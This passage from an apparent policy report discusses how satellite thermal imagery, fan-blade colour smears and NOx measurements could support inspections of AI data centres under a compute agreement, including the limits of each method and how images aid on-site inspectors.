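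The evidence so far comes mainly from SatVu, the company that sells the images. In December 2025, it published a thermal picture of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas that it said showed activity inside (SatVu, 2025). The picture was probably about two years old, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The closest parallel to a data centre shutting down comes from May 2026, when SatVu released HotSat-2 images that it said showed an Indian oil refinery running below capacity, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*.

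Nobody appears to have published a test of whether satellites can detect such a shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. An operator could run a good, fairly simple test by switching off some of its halls on secret dates and asking analysts to identify the dates and halls from the images.

Ordinary satellite photographs may also show whether cooling fans are running. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was operating, based partly on coloured smears over its cooling-tower fans. Satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. If the smears vanished the day after notice of an inspection, inspectors would have a reason to ask what had stopped, though the explanation might be innocent,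 since a site needs fewer fans on a cold day.

Satellite measurements of air pollution are too slow to reveal a brief shutdown. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used them to detect the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2, a site with about 770,000 accelerators. The instrument observes the United States every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, and a usable estimate required averaging two weeks of data. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. A two-day shutdown would lower a two-week average by about 124 kg an hour, well within the random error of 213 kg an hour. The method would not have detected the turbines at all if they had met the limits in the permit for the permanent plant.

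Thermal images also can't show what the accelerators are computing. If a host replaced a banned run with a permitted one, the facility would produce about as much heat as before.

### Using the images in an inspection

The requesting state would first use overhead images to draw the requested perimeter. At half a metre per pixel, the required 10-metre gap between the perimeter and any building is 20 pixels wide, so the state can usually draw the perimeter correctly without visiting. The images also show outlying facilities that the state might want to include. The power plant for Colossus 2, for example, is about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre. The plant's records could show how heavily the data centre's computers had been used, but a single perimeter around both sites would enclose much more land.

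Images can also reveal exits that the host hasn't mentioned. The host must give inspectors a map or sketch of the site before they go in, and the inspectors can compare it with recent images. High-resolution images show security fences, entrances and roads, and a track through a field may show where vehicles have been leaving without using a gate. Older images could show tunnels or cable trenches that builders later covered, and finding a trench would also help inspectors trace the fibres.

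Inspectors need at least two images to check the host's vehicle log. Suppose an image from 2 p.m. shows three trailers at the docks and one from 5 p.m. shows none, but the log records only two departures in between. Either the third trailer is still on the site or its departure was not logged, and the inspectors can ask to see it. Without a log, as in the unmonitored period, the same images would show only that three trailers had moved, though the inspectors could still ask for the trailers' delivery notes.

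A recent image could also help a small team decide where to stand. If it shows trucks gathering near a back gate, the first pair of inspectors should go there. This works only if the image reaches them within an hour or two, so the Secretariat would need an analyst on duty and a secure connection to the team.

The inspectors should treat images from the accuser with some caution, since it might choose only the pictures that support its case. The Secretariat could buy its own commercial images of the same site from the same days. Ideally, it would order them before notifying the host, while they can still show how many trucks are normally at the docks.
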